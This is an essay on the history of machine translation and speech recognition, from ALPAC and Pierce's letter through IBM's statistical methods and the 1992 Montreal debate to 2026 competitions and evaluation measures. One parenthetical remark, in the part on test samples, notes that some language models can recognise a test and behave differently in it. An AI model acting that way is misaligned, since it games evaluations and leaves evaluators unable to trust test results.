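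Liberman presents the ALPAC report as an early case of the science-first argument, but Wilks says people often forget that the report was about economics. On his reading, the committee found that machines could not compete economically with human translators at the same quality, and it did not judge whether machine translation was good science.

Both readings have some support, since the committee recommended basic research. But a finding about cost can become outdated without any new theory. Wilks says that SYSTRAN, a commercial translation program of the older, non-statistical kind, later won the economic argument by showing a market existed for its quality at its price. ALPAC is therefore reasonable evidence that machine translation was poor value for money in 1966, but weak evidence for either premise.

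### Pierce's letter and the 1988 review

Pierce's 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* was much blunter, and people listened because Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In the passages that Liberman quotes, Pierce compares speech researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". The typical one builds an elaborate system that either does very little or "flops in an obscure way". Premise 1 is Pierce's claim that all this time and money produces no "simple, clear, sure knowledge", and that the work was "an experience, not an experiment".

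The letter also contains most of premise 2. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which borrows the letter's title, summarises Pierce's example of a noisy train. A native English speaker can follow a conversation there that a foreigner with fluent English cannot, because listeners hear only part of what people say and guess the rest. Pierce concluded that a general speech typewriter was "simply impossible" without intelligence and knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. In the quoted passages, he does not say that only a scientific theory could supply that knowledge, but Liberman says the "clear implication" is that engineers should wait for one.

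The letter had large effects. Furui says that Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it only some years later, when the researcher Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman says that most other American groups left the field or kept to easy problems, such as recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary. But the halt was not complete. Jelinek recalls that the US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) started a six-year project on speech understanding in 1971.

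A similar attitude was still around in 1988, when IBM's researchers submitted their first translation results to Coling, a conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek reprints part of the rejection, in which the anonymous reviewer wrote that Weaver had recognised the statistical approach by 1949, that everyone had recognised it as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science."

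That review's historical argument is weak because no one in 1950 had the computers or the millions of paired sentences needed for a serious test. Wilks notes that even a 1956 article on the idea contained virtually no experiments. The remark about science is more reasonable than it sounds, because reviewers for a research conference can fairly ask what readers will learn from a system besides the fact that it runs. Pierce's first complaint was the same, and a good translation score does not fully resolve it.

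### IBM's speech group and its linguists

IBM set up its speech group in early 1972, about three years after Pierce's letter. According to Jelinek, the company feared customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and hoped speech would use more of it. Managers assumed the group would need linguists and lent it three. Only four of the other members knew anything about speech.

Jelinek says that the group kept a promise to management that by 1984 it would recognise sentences from real office correspondence in nearly real time. The conditions were still easy, because speakers read aloud into a close microphone, paused between words and had first trained the system on their own voices.

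IBM's group never had a theory of how people understand speech, but its method fits Pierce's description of listening quite well. Pierce said that listeners combine a little sound with a lot of expectation. In IBM's recogniser, the expectation came from the language model, which the group built by counting three-word sequences in text. So Pierce may have been right that a recogniser needs knowledge of English but, if Liberman reads the letter correctly, wrong about where engineers would have to get it.

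The linguists went back to their old department at about the time the group switched from artificial sentences to real ones. Their return is relevant to a famous remark, usually attributed to Jelinek, that "Every time I fire a linguist", the performance of the speech recogniser "goes up". *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) cites two sources for the remark, a Wikiquote page and Jelinek's 2004 talk at LREC, a conference on language resources. The talk is the better source because it is Jelinek's own, although he gave it long after the linguists had left.

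The remark is a joke rather than a finding, and Jelinek's 2009 account mentions no firings. It describes a group that disliked its own trigram model and was "sure" that grammar would improve it. In 1987 the group paid Lancaster University for a *treebank*, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. It wanted ordinary native speakers to do the marking instead of experts, because it thought that quantity mattered most and that mistakes would cancel out. The group also tried using the parts of speech of the preceding words to improve its predictions, but this did not help. Jelinek summarized the approach in 2009: "The knowledge of linguists is added wherever it fits." He had once wanted to become a linguist, after sitting in on Chomsky's lectures at MIT.

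In 2010 Liberman described speech recognition and machine translation as "quite workable in many applications", and both are now everyday products. Premise 2 is therefore false for these tasks. People can still argue about whether the machines have anything like a native speaker's knowledge, but engineers did not need a theory of that knowledge to build them.

### Shared tasks

A working product does not refute premise 1, since its builders may have been lucky and learned nothing. Liberman credits Jelinek's approach with turning speech research into an experiment in Pierce's sense. Researchers fix the training recordings, test recordings and scoring method in advance, then use them to compare algorithms.

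A standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "how many ships were in port" and the machine writes "how many chips were port", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2 out of 6, or 33%. If a researcher changes one part of the recogniser and the rate on a large test set falls to 30%, the change probably helped. Another laboratory can check the result on the same recordings, and neither needs to know why the change helped.

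In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA and extended the method to competitions between research groups. Liberman says the main aim at first was to convince sceptics that the programme would avoid the "glamour and deceit" Pierce had complained about. Researchers grumbled that the constant tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the tests also gave newcomers a defined problem and the data to work on it, and gave funders evidence of gradual progress when there was no product to show. According to an abstract from a 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the method began as a precaution against fraud but turned out to be an extraordinarily effective way for researchers to share techniques.

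Sharing data took organised effort. IBM donated its paired Canadian parliamentary text in 1989. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) say in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium started in 1992 because researchers' limited access to data was holding the field back.

Liberman's central claim is that this system let a great many small improvements accumulate over decades, without any major breakthrough. The arithmetic is plausible, since twenty changes that each remove 5% of the remaining errors would together remove about 64% of the original errors if their effects combine fully.

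Progress in speech technology has been uneven. Church and Liberman describe surveys that asked speech experts when various results would arrive. In 1997 the experts said the results were about a decade away, and in 2003 they said they were still about a decade away. Church and Liberman see little evidence of progress between those years. They credit neural networks with most of the later gains, which looks more like a change of method than a long series of small adjustments. But neural networks did not come from a prior theory either, and Church and Liberman think shared tests helped the networks win acceptance because people could check whether they worked.

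Premise 1 is false as stated, but a weaker version still holds. Shared tasks mostly build knowledge of which methods score well on which tests, and much less knowledge of why. Church has complained that the literature is "turning into a giant leaderboard", in which the numbers keep improving while insight declines. Liberman hopes that the order can be reversed, with engineers' tools helping scientists find patterns in huge collections of speech and text, as the microscope and telescope revealed things that nobody had seen.

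### The alchemy exchange

The argument came back in 2017, when machine learning was working very well. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that the field had become "alchemy". *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains the charge as a growing dependence on tricks that work in practice but people understand very poorly. It compares this to cryptography before the theoretical work of Shannon, and of Diffie and Hellman, and adds that alchemists made real discoveries too.

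Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued that inventions have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. Complaining about the missing theory, he wrote, is "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". In his view, theory comes later because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes important in practice.

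The computer is a bad example of engineering coming before science, because much of the theory came before the machine. George Boole published his logic in 1854, and Turing described a universal computing machine mathematically in 1936. Church and Liberman write that Shannon's master's thesis of 1937 made digital computers possible by showing how to turn expressions of Boolean logic into electrical circuits. Their table, based on examples like LeCun's, dates the computer to 1941–1945 and computer science to 1950–1960. Those dates seem to support LeCun, but the later ones refer to the university subject rather than the theory behind the machine.

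The steam engine is a better example. The same table dates its invention to between 1595 and 1715 and the start of thermodynamics to 1824, so engineers had working engines for more than a century before the theory. This case shows that science does not have to come first, but not that engineering "almost always" does. A list of famous inventions could not establish that, because it leaves out the projects that failed for lack of a theory. Gilbert, a critic quoted in VentureBeat, also objects that engineering of this kind was historically built on natural science, which is a fair point about the computer, at least.

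Rahimi's answer was mild, and none of its proposals require anyone to stop building. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory," and called it a problem of teaching. Rahimi argued that experts build good models from long experience, but that this looks something like magic to newcomers because experts discuss whole systems instead of small parts. Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, and agreed that alchemical methods are important because they speed up the work. A follow-up paper with several colleagues, described in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, recommended removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether the whole still works.

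### A theory of deep learning in 2026

Anyone who wanted a theory of neural networks before deploying them would still be waiting. Simon and colleagues think one is emerging and propose to call it "learning mechanics." Its calculations from first principles would have to closely match experimental results, which is a demanding standard. They compare this theory to physics, and research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology.

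Some useful predictions already exist, and Nguyen gives two main examples in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. One comes from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, which are much simpler to analyse than real ones. Developers can use it to work out how to change the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, as a network gets bigger. The other is the *scaling law*, which relates a model's final error to the amount of computing power, data or parameters. In its simplest form, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the error by the same factor. If one increase takes the error from 4.0 to 3.2 (invented figures), the next should take it to about 2.56. This lets developers estimate the result of an expensive training run before they pay for it.

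A scaling law is more like the fitted tide table than the equations of moving water. Researchers fit it to past training runs and extend the curve, and Nguyen notes that they are still revising its exact form. Nguyen adds that developers often cannot yet use theory to predict when a network will stay reliable, and that theory does not yet provide a general way to identify inputs that are too different from the training data.

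Older theory was sometimes worse than no theory. Nguyen explains that classical results suggested that very large models would do badly on new cases and that training would get stuck at poor solutions. In practice, larger networks often do better, and training usually succeeds. LeCun says this kind of thinking led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees. LeCun is hardly neutral, having worked on neural networks throughout. But the example shows that people who wait for theory may end up following existing theory that is wrong, a drawback of step 3 that its supporters tend to leave out.

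Step 3 is therefore bad advice for research, where a failed experiment mostly wastes time and money. It is more plausible for systems that can hurt people. Rahimi made this distinction in a passage that Live Science quotes: "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine." Rahimi worried about systems that govern healthcare and influence elections. Developers of such systems currently rely on testing and monitoring, which Nguyen describes as a substitute for prior understanding.

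## The 1992 dispute over statistical machine translation

IBM's researchers met their critics in Montreal on 25–27 June 1992, at a conference on machine translation. The organisers sensed that the field was moving towards statistics and made the disagreement the theme of the conference, titling the proceedings *Empiricist vs. Rationalist Methods in MT* (TMI, 1992). *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground* (Whitecomb, 1992) reports that four years earlier an IBM speaker had apologised at length for using no linguistics. His colleague Robert Mercer, who was the star of the Montreal conference, made no apologies there.

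The participants argued about whether the builders of a translation system must be able to explain why it works. Several also made predictions that can be checked against the later history of machine translation.

### What the two labels meant

In his report on the Montreal conference (MT News International, 1992), John Hutchins explains that "rationalists" translated by rules drawn from linguistics and cognitive science, while "empiricists" worked from large collections of text, using statistics, stored examples or neural networks. Both words have broader meanings in philosophy, where a rationalist holds that some knowledge is innate or comes from reasoning, and an empiricist holds that knowledge comes from experience.

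Hutchins adds that most participants questioned the labels, since everyone claimed to be empirical and nobody claimed to be irrational. Farwell, in *In Defense of Rationalist Approaches to MT Research*, argued that both camps form hypotheses, test them on data and revise them. They differed, in his view, in where they got their data and hypotheses. Empiricists collect existing translations, while rationalists ask people to produce new ones under controlled conditions. Empiricists derive their hypotheses by fitting a mathematical model, while rationalists accept them from any source, including intuition, if they are explicit enough to test.

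Steve Richardson of Microsoft later complained about the labels in a letter (Language Industry Monitor, *TMI '92*, 1992). He wrote that many people had reasoned at length about how to apply statistics, and that many builders of rule-based systems had examined a good deal of data.

Mitchell's *Whether Something Works* reports, from an audio recording of the closing debate, that the linguist Geoffrey Sampson pointed out another confusion. The labels covered both a claim about human nature and a view about engineering, and the first doesn't settle the second. Someone can believe that children are born knowing no grammar and still think that a programmer should write grammar rules into a translation system.

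### Mercer's test

Mercer called his keynote "Rationalist MT: another cargo cult or just plain snake oil?" The text is lost, but Hutchins summarised it. "Cargo cult" referred to wishful thinking with no factual foundation, and "snake oil" referred to researchers deceived by their own theories. Empiricists cared about whether something works. Mercer predicted that rationalist methods would be "on the scrapheap five years from now".

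Mercer's evidence came from speech recognition, where results had improved dramatically after probabilities replaced hand-written rules about sounds. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University objected that speech recognition was hardly a success. Mercer replied that it was an incredible success compared with the rule-based kind. Martin Kay of Xerox objected that words that depend on each other can be far apart in written text, which had apparently not mattered for speech. Kay's objection is stronger because it identifies a difference between the two tasks that affects a model with a three-word window.

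### Wilks's case against pure statistics

Yorick Wilks gave the keynote for the rationalists and probably conceded more than some of them wanted. He agreed that success defines the task, accepted the usual tests, and told his own side not to change how systems were judged because the rationalists were doing badly. He also advised them not to argue that statistics cannot handle metaphor. IBM's system had no explicit treatment of metaphor, but he thought that many of the sentences it translated acceptably were probably metaphorical.

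Both keynote speakers thought it mattered whether a system works, but they disagreed about whether a method could keep improving if its builders couldn't explain its results.

IBM's group was proud of not needing French speakers, and Wilks called its position a "French room", after the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese handles Chinese text by following instructions. Wilks asked why IBM's system got 40–50% of sentences right rather than 100%. Western languages are supposedly about 50% redundant, meaning that a person guessing an unknown sentence word by word needs to be told only half the words. One possible answer was that statistics worked by exploiting this redundancy, in which case the method might have a ceiling at about that level. But if IBM's answer was that there was nothing to explain, Wilks wrote, it was in "the world of the witch-doctor",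 who does something and notices that it sometimes works.

The redundancy argument is weak because the two percentages measure different things. One concerns guessing the next word of a text, and the other is the share of whole sentences that a judge found acceptable. A translation system is also given the French sentence, while a person guessing an unknown sentence has no source text to work from.

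The witch-doctor comparison is also unfair in one respect. IBM tested its system on new sentences, counted the failures and published them. Doing the same with a treatment and patients would be a step toward a clinical trial. The researchers could also trace some failures to the search or to the models, but they couldn't say how much the method would eventually achieve.

Wilks had three other reasons to expect a ceiling:

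- Statistical methods for finding documents had made quick early progress and then stalled below about 80%, after more than 35 years of work on an easier task.
- IBM's program for pairing up sentences was, he said, only 80% correct, so the translations built on it could hardly do better.
- The language model looked at three words at a time, and he thought that even four would take too much computing.

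He also thought IBM had already reached the limit of its statistical approach and was borrowing from linguistics to get past it. In the folktale of stone soup, a traveller offers to make soup from a stone and gets the villagers to add everything that gives it flavour. IBM's additions included tables of word endings and labels for word senses. Mitchell describes others from IBM's Montreal paper, such as rearranging questions so that the French and English versions looked more alike.

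This is good evidence against the claim that pure statistics was enough in 1992, but not against Mercer's test, which allows any ingredient that improves the results. IBM was open about the additions by then. It presented them at the conference and said that it kept whichever ones helped.

Another objection was about how to correct errors. When a rule-based system makes a mistake, a linguist can look for the faulty rule and change it. With IBM's method, Wilks said, "you just provide more data". He admitted that this objection was hard to make precise.

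More data was also hard to get. Few language pairs had anything like Hansard, and those that did were often ones that the rule-based program SYSTRAN already handled fairly well. SYSTRAN was still ahead of IBM's system in US government tests. According to Whitecomb, Lynette Hirschman of MIT said from the floor that the cost of parallel text was stopping the statistical approach from spreading. Mercer suggested starting with a single pair, such as English and French.

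### The mock debate

The conference closed with a "medieval disputation", in which each speaker had to defend methods he did not use. Graeme Hirst and Ronald Kaplan spoke for the empiricists, and Sampson and Kenneth Church for the rationalists. What they said is therefore poor evidence of what they believed. Church, for example, mocked statistics as a free lunch whose "wrong answers are quite cheap", but he worked on statistical methods at AT&T. Mitchell also quotes an article from the same period in which Church and Eduard Hovy argued that "crummy" translation has good uses if people choose them well.

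The most important exchange was between Hirst and Kaplan, the two speakers on the empiricist side. Hirst asked how anyone who couldn't understand such a complicated structure was "going to assess whether you've succeeded". Kaplan answered that one compares how the system behaves with how people behave, and said of this comparison, "It's not a hard problem, it's an empirical question." He thought that charting everything inside the system was crazy because nobody would ever manage it.

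Kaplan was right that a judge can mark a translation without knowing how the translator produced it, as teachers do with language exams. But the comparison is harder than he made it sound, because people don't all behave alike.

Farwell asked bilingual people to translate a sentence from a news story about a company takeover into Spanish, German, Chinese or Japanese: "NCR said it had not decided whether its board would meet before then." Most left out the "it" before "had not decided", and one Chinese version used "they" instead. Several expanded "board" to "board of directors". Farwell considered the translations adequate even though they differed, and the translators had needed the rest of the story to work out what the sentence meant. He took this as support for studying how people interpret a text in context, but he called his own defence of rationalism weak. He conceded that if rules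 can account for each variation, some statistical account must exist as well.

Judges also differ in how they score the same translation. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten annotators with degrees in English gave each of the same 651 translations a score out of 100, and the scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points on average. Even with perfect judges, Kaplan's comparison would cover only the sentences that someone had compared. Hirst worried about a structure too complicated for anyone to work out what it would do with the rest.

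Sampson argued for rules because people already know a lot about language and should give that knowledge to the computer. He saw no reason to let it discover from Hansard that "marquées d'un astérisque" corresponds to "starred". That is sensible for one phrase, but a language has far too many such facts for people to write them all down. Kay, who summed up, thought both sides were considering too little. He believed a real empiricism about translation would also have to cover how readers interpret texts and when a given text is appropriate.

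### What became of the ceiling

Rule-based translation lasted longer than Mercer predicted. In late 1997, by which time he had expected it to be discarded, the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, a popular free web translator that ran on the rule-based system SYSTRAN. Google also used SYSTRAN for many languages until 2007, when it finished moving to its own statistical system.

By then researchers had replaced IBM's word-by-word model with *phrase-based* translation. A phrase-based system stores short runs of words with their possible translations and a probability for each. It can translate "to go" as "aller" in one unit, which IBM's 1990 model could not do. The runs don't have to be grammatical phrases. Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu reported in 2003 that adding a linguistic constraint, which kept only the grammatical ones, made the translations worse.

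Neural translation became the dominant method around 2016. A single network takes in the whole source sentence as lists of numbers and produces the translation one word at a time. Each choice can depend on every word of the source and every word already produced, so the three-word window no longer applies. The network also needs no separate table of word alignments.

Most of the newest systems are large language models, which developers train first on text in many languages and then on tasks such as translation. Because these models learn much of each language from ordinary text, they need far less parallel text than IBM's method did.

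Wilks was right that IBM's model could improve only so far, but the limit applied to that kind of model and not to statistical methods in general. Neural systems contain less hand-written grammar than IBM's 1992 system and translate far better. Wilks had dismissed longer windows of text as impractical, joking that chains of 75,000 words would make it trivial to generate whole novels. This was a reasonable objection to a table of counts, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ different four-word sequences. A neural network calculates probabilities instead of looking them up in such a table, and some current models can process well over 75,000 words at once. Wilks also couldn't imagine purely statistical methods summarising texts or answering questions, which chatbots now do every day.

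### The 2026 competition

WMT is a yearly machine translation competition. WMT (2026) covered 23 language pairs and used whole documents instead of single sentences. It also tested whether systems follow instructions, such as keeping to a glossary or a formal tone.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical modern entry, which uses no grammar of the source or target language. A language model drafts a translation and is then prompted to refine it, producing a pool of candidates. Language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote, and the winner is submitted. On the previous year's test, comparing pairs worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately.

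*Hy-MT3* gives scores for many systems on 20 of the language pairs. Language models judged each output by comparing it with a reference translation. A model in "thinking" mode produces intermediate reasoning before it answers.

| System | DeepSeek and Qwen models as judges | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (thinking) | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (thinking) | 89.5 | 81.7 |
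| Claude-Opus-5.5 (thinking) | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3, 30B version | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Hy-MT2, 30B version | 73.0 | 75.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the judges in the first column, so it was partly marking its own work. It still comes ahead of the others here under the second judge, but by less than two points over GPT-6.1-Sol. The order of the top systems is therefore uncertain, while the gap between them and the older ones is large under both sets of judges. (WMT's official evaluation uses human judges instead.)

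In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used an automatic evaluator to rank the translations entered in 21 language pairs. Machine drafts corrected by people came first or second in every pair where they were entered, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, around the middle of the table. This might mean that machines now beat unaided translators, or that the evaluator scores machine-like wording more highly. Kim and colleagues say they need human judgements to interpret the result. Either way, Kaplan's comparison has become harder to make as the machines have improved.

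The shortage of data is much less serious than it was in 1992. Tencent's model went from 38 languages to 102 in one generation. On 64 less common languages paired with Chinese, the score of its 30B version rose from 63.9 to 91.5. But the WMT scores in the table leave out translation from English into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, three of the smallest languages in the competition.

Rules and grammar haven't disappeared from the field. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the conference programme, lists a system for Northern Sámi and English that Flammie Pirinen built from dictionaries and translation rules. It also lists one by Samuel Frontull and colleagues that gives a language model explicit linguistic knowledge. Richardson's forecast that people would go on using both rules and statistics has held up better than Mercer's talk of a scrapheap, although statistics has taken a far larger share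 than Richardson expected.

### "I saw several fall"

Wilks gave examples that seemed to need reasoning rather than statistics, including a sentence he had used since 1975: "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." In Spanish, "several" is "varias" if the women fell and "varios" if the soldiers did. French avoids the problem because "plusieurs" covers both. A translator picks "varias" because people tend to fall when they are shot. Wilks couldn't imagine how any serious statistical method would get this right, and he ruled out the trick of always choosing the masculine, which would be wrong here anyway.

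But one correct translation of the sentence proves very little. A system that always chose the nearest noun before "several" would pick "women" and also produce "varias", without any information about shooting. And a language model may have seen the sentence in training, since it has been in print for half a century.

A better test would change the ending. Translating "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several reload" requires "varios", which the nearest-noun rule gets wrong. A system that chose correctly for both endings, over many new pairs like this, would have to be using the meanings of the verbs to work out who did what.

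A statistical model could learn this, since texts about shooting often say who fell. Wilks accepted that a large enough body of text would contain a statistical trace of any such pattern, but he doubted that anyone could gather the data or do the computation. That doubt now looks wrong, because language models have done well for years on similar English puzzles, known as Winograd schemas, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to.

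It is less clear how reliably current systems do this while translating. A system that can answer a direct question about who fell may still choose the wrong ending in the middle of a long document, and one wrong ending hardly affects an overall score. Researchers are still working on the problem. The WMT programme includes a paper on pronoun-specific feedback for translation systems and a test for "male default" in translation from Turkish, in which one pronoun, "o", means both "he" and "she". Defaulting to the male pronoun is much the same trick that he ruled out in 1992.

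### Repairing a system without rules

Before building Hy-MT3, Tencent's team analysed 5,000 of its predecessor's translations of real-world material. *Hy-MT3* reports that 56% had at least one accuracy problem and 21% left something out or added something. IBM's first results look at least as good, but they came from an easier test, which used short sentences from a single source and a much looser standard. In the new model, the share of outputs with omissions or additions fell by 74%, to between 5% and 6%, and the share with mistranslations fell by 43%.

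So developers can greatly reduce a whole class of errors without writing a rule for it, a possibility left out of the repair objection. Fixing a single error is still difficult. In a rule-based system, a linguist can change the rule that caused it and look up which other sentences use that rule. The developers of a neural system can train it on more examples, but they usually can't tell in advance which other translations will change, so they have to retest the whole system.

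Machine translation has improved enormously since 1992, but the witch-doctor complaint has become harder to answer in one way. Nobody can read a neural network's weights as they could read the entries in IBM's tables, so the reasons for any single choice are harder to find.

Users can correct the system by telling it in plain words what to do, a method nobody in Montreal discussed. For example, they can give it a glossary or ask it to leave certain codes alone. These instructions are rules, but a language model follows them only most of the time. Tencent cut the share of outputs that broke an instruction by 40%, so more than half of the failures remained. A single damaged formatting tag can stop a video game from working, so developers who use these systems still have good reason to check with an ordinary program that every tag is there.

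## Judging by tests whether a system is adequate

At Montreal, Kaplan proposed to judge a translation system by comparing its behaviour with people's. Developers still rely on a fuller version of this argument:

1. The system did well on a sample of cases.
2. The sample resembles the cases the system will meet in use.
3. The test measures what matters in that use.
4. The remaining errors are tolerable, or somebody catches them.
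5. So the system is adequate, meaning good enough for that use.

People can make this argument without knowing how the system works, which is a large part of its appeal. But a good score is evidence only for premise 1, and the other premises need separate evidence.

### How the premises can fail

A system may do well on a test by luck. Suppose it translates 300 sentences without a dangerous error. If it makes such errors in a fraction *p* of sentences, the chance that the test finds none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The testers therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. At that rate, a service that translates a million sentences a day would make nearly 10,000 dangerous errors.

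The test sample may also be easier than the real work. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated machine translation. *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1991) calls this "a canned demo of the worst kind", because the builders had prepared for a small text they already knew. Ten years later the ALPAC committee found the demonstration's output more readable than that of four newer systems, which had to translate large amounts of unseen text. The comparison was unfair to the newer systems, but the demonstration had led people to expect more of them.

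Candide, IBM's later version of its statistical translation system, is a milder example. DellaPietra and DellaPietra, in *Candide*, report that the 1993 version accurately translated 62% of randomly chosen parliamentary sentences of up to 15 words, compared with 45% a year earlier. That is real progress, but it is weak evidence about long sentences in a newspaper. (Some of today's language models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.)

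Even a representative sample is of little use with the wrong measure. Dropping "not" from "do not take this with alcohol" raises a speech recogniser's word error rate by the same amount as dropping "this".

Whether the remaining errors are tolerable depends on the use. A mistranslated sentence in a hotel review is a nuisance, but in a patient's discharge instructions it could be dangerous. Anyone assigned to catch the errors needs a way to notice them.

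### Other meanings of "adequate"

In the 1960s Noam Chomsky distinguished three standards of adequacy in linguistics. A grammar is *observationally adequate* if it correctly covers the sentences that linguists have observed. It is *descriptively adequate* if it also captures what native speakers know about their language, such as the two meanings of "Flying planes can be dangerous". A general theory of language is *explanatorily adequate* if it accounts for how children arrive at the right grammar from the limited speech they hear.

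A system can be adequate for a use without meeting any of these standards. A phrasebook contains no theory of grammar, but it is good enough for ordering lunch. Conversely, a theory that explained how children learn French would not by itself give an engineer a working translator.

The *adequacy score* used in translation testing is different again, since it measures how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys. A translation with a high score may read too badly to publish, and one with a low score may still be good enough for deciding whether an article is worth sending to a professional translator.

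### The US government's evaluations

The defence research agency DARPA, also called ARPA at the time, funded three translation projects in the early 1990s. Candide translated French using statistics, Pangloss translated Spanish using linguistic rules and stored knowledge, and Lingstat helped a person translate Japanese. DARPA wanted to compare them even though they differed in language, method and amount of human help.

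*Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by White, O'Connell and Carlson, describes the two parts of the first attempt, made in 1992. In one, professionals translated *Wall Street Journal* articles into the three languages, the systems translated them back into English, and twelve people answered multiple-choice questions about the results. In the other, panels of three professional translators graded the output for each language.

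Both methods had problems. White, O'Connell and O'Mara, in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explain that nobody could tell whether a wrong answer came from the system or from the professional who had translated the article out of English. The panels were hard to recruit and had trouble agreeing. The organisers also had to alter the panels' grading scale, a government scale for human translators, because the machines made so many errors.

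In 1993 the organisers replaced the panels with people who needed to know only English. White and O'Connell, in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, give the design. There were 22 texts per language, eight of them general news and 14 about company mergers and acquisitions. Eleven native speakers of American English graded the translations, and none of them saw two versions of the same text. They used three measures:

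- **Fluency:** They graded each sentence from 1 to 5 on how well formed it was as English.
- **Adequacy:** They compared the translation with an expert's version, which the organisers had divided into fragments of about 11 words. They graded from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning was present.
- **Comprehension:** They answered test questions about some of the texts, using only the information in the translation.

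White and O'Connell divided the average grades by 5, so a fluency score of .580 means an average of 2.9 out of 5. SYSTRAN was the benchmark for French.

| French to English, 1993 | Fluency | Adequacy score | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candide, automatic | .580 | .670 | .729 |
| SYSTRAN, automatic | .540 | .743 | .813 |
| Candide, with a novice translator | .838 | .850 | .896 |

Candide's English read slightly better than SYSTRAN's but conveyed less of the French. The adequacy gap is about a third of a grade and is fairly reliable because it comes from roughly 700 fragments per system, although a single person graded each translation. SYSTRAN's lead in comprehension is much weaker evidence. All the comprehension scores White and O'Connell give are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 questions per system. If so, SYSTRAN's lead was 39 correct answers to 35, which could easily be chance.

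In January 1994 the organisers ran a larger round, with 30 graders and 13 commercial or institutional systems. A commercial program called XLT beat Candide on all three measures for French. Candide's own scores rose from 1993 to 1994, from about .475 to .524 for fluency and from about .588 to .638 for adequacy, when both years are put on the 1994 scale. Its original 1993 scores were higher because the lowest grade then counted as .2 instead of 0.

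SYSTRAN's comprehension result for that round is hard to interpret. White, O'Connell and O'Mara list it as .684, the lowest for French and well below Candide's .781, but they also write that SYSTRAN had improved on all three measures since 1993. These statements conflict, because SYSTRAN scored .813 in 1993. The 1993 comprehension result is therefore poor evidence that SYSTRAN was easier to understand.

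### Fluent text with the wrong meaning

A reader who doesn't know French can't check a doubtful sentence against the original and has only the English to judge by. Bad English is at least a sign that the translation may be wrong. If the English is smooth, the reader has no reason to ask for help and won't notice the errors they were supposed to catch. In 1993 this was still a minor danger, because few readers would have trusted text with an average fluency grade of 2.9 out of 5.

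In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found that neural translation systems working on unfamiliar subject matter could produce fluent sentences with little connection to the source. Each word depends on both the source and the words already produced, so a system can continue a plausible sentence even when the source has little influence.

Current translation systems still make fluent errors. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that at least eight out of ten systems got wrong. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a form of "sestra", which means a female nurse. An English speaker who knows no Czech would not notice the error.

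Even people who know both languages can overlook such errors. Zouhar and colleagues had 22 bilingual people grade translations of 317 examples, first without help and then with a note on what to check. With the notes, the average grade fell from 77.0 to 68.1 out of 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 52.9 to 39.5 for the weaker GPT-5.4 Mini, but rose from 81.4 to 90.8 for the human translations. The graders had probably missed some errors at first, although they may also have taken certain errors more seriously because of the notes. The examples were chosen to be difficult, so these figures don't measure how often systems fail on ordinary text.

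On ordinary text, the best systems may now have the opposite weakness from Candide's. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) studied translations from English into Russian by leading systems of 2024 and concluded that the best may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still lagging in fluency. This is encouraging for the average sentence in a language pair with plenty of training data, but it doesn't help a reader find the sentences that are wrong.

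### BLEU

The January 1994 evaluation required 23,060 separate judgements. Developers who want to test a small change every day cannot wait for that, so in 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced an automatic measure called BLEU. It counts how many short runs of words a machine translation shares with one or more human translations, called references:

*BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)*

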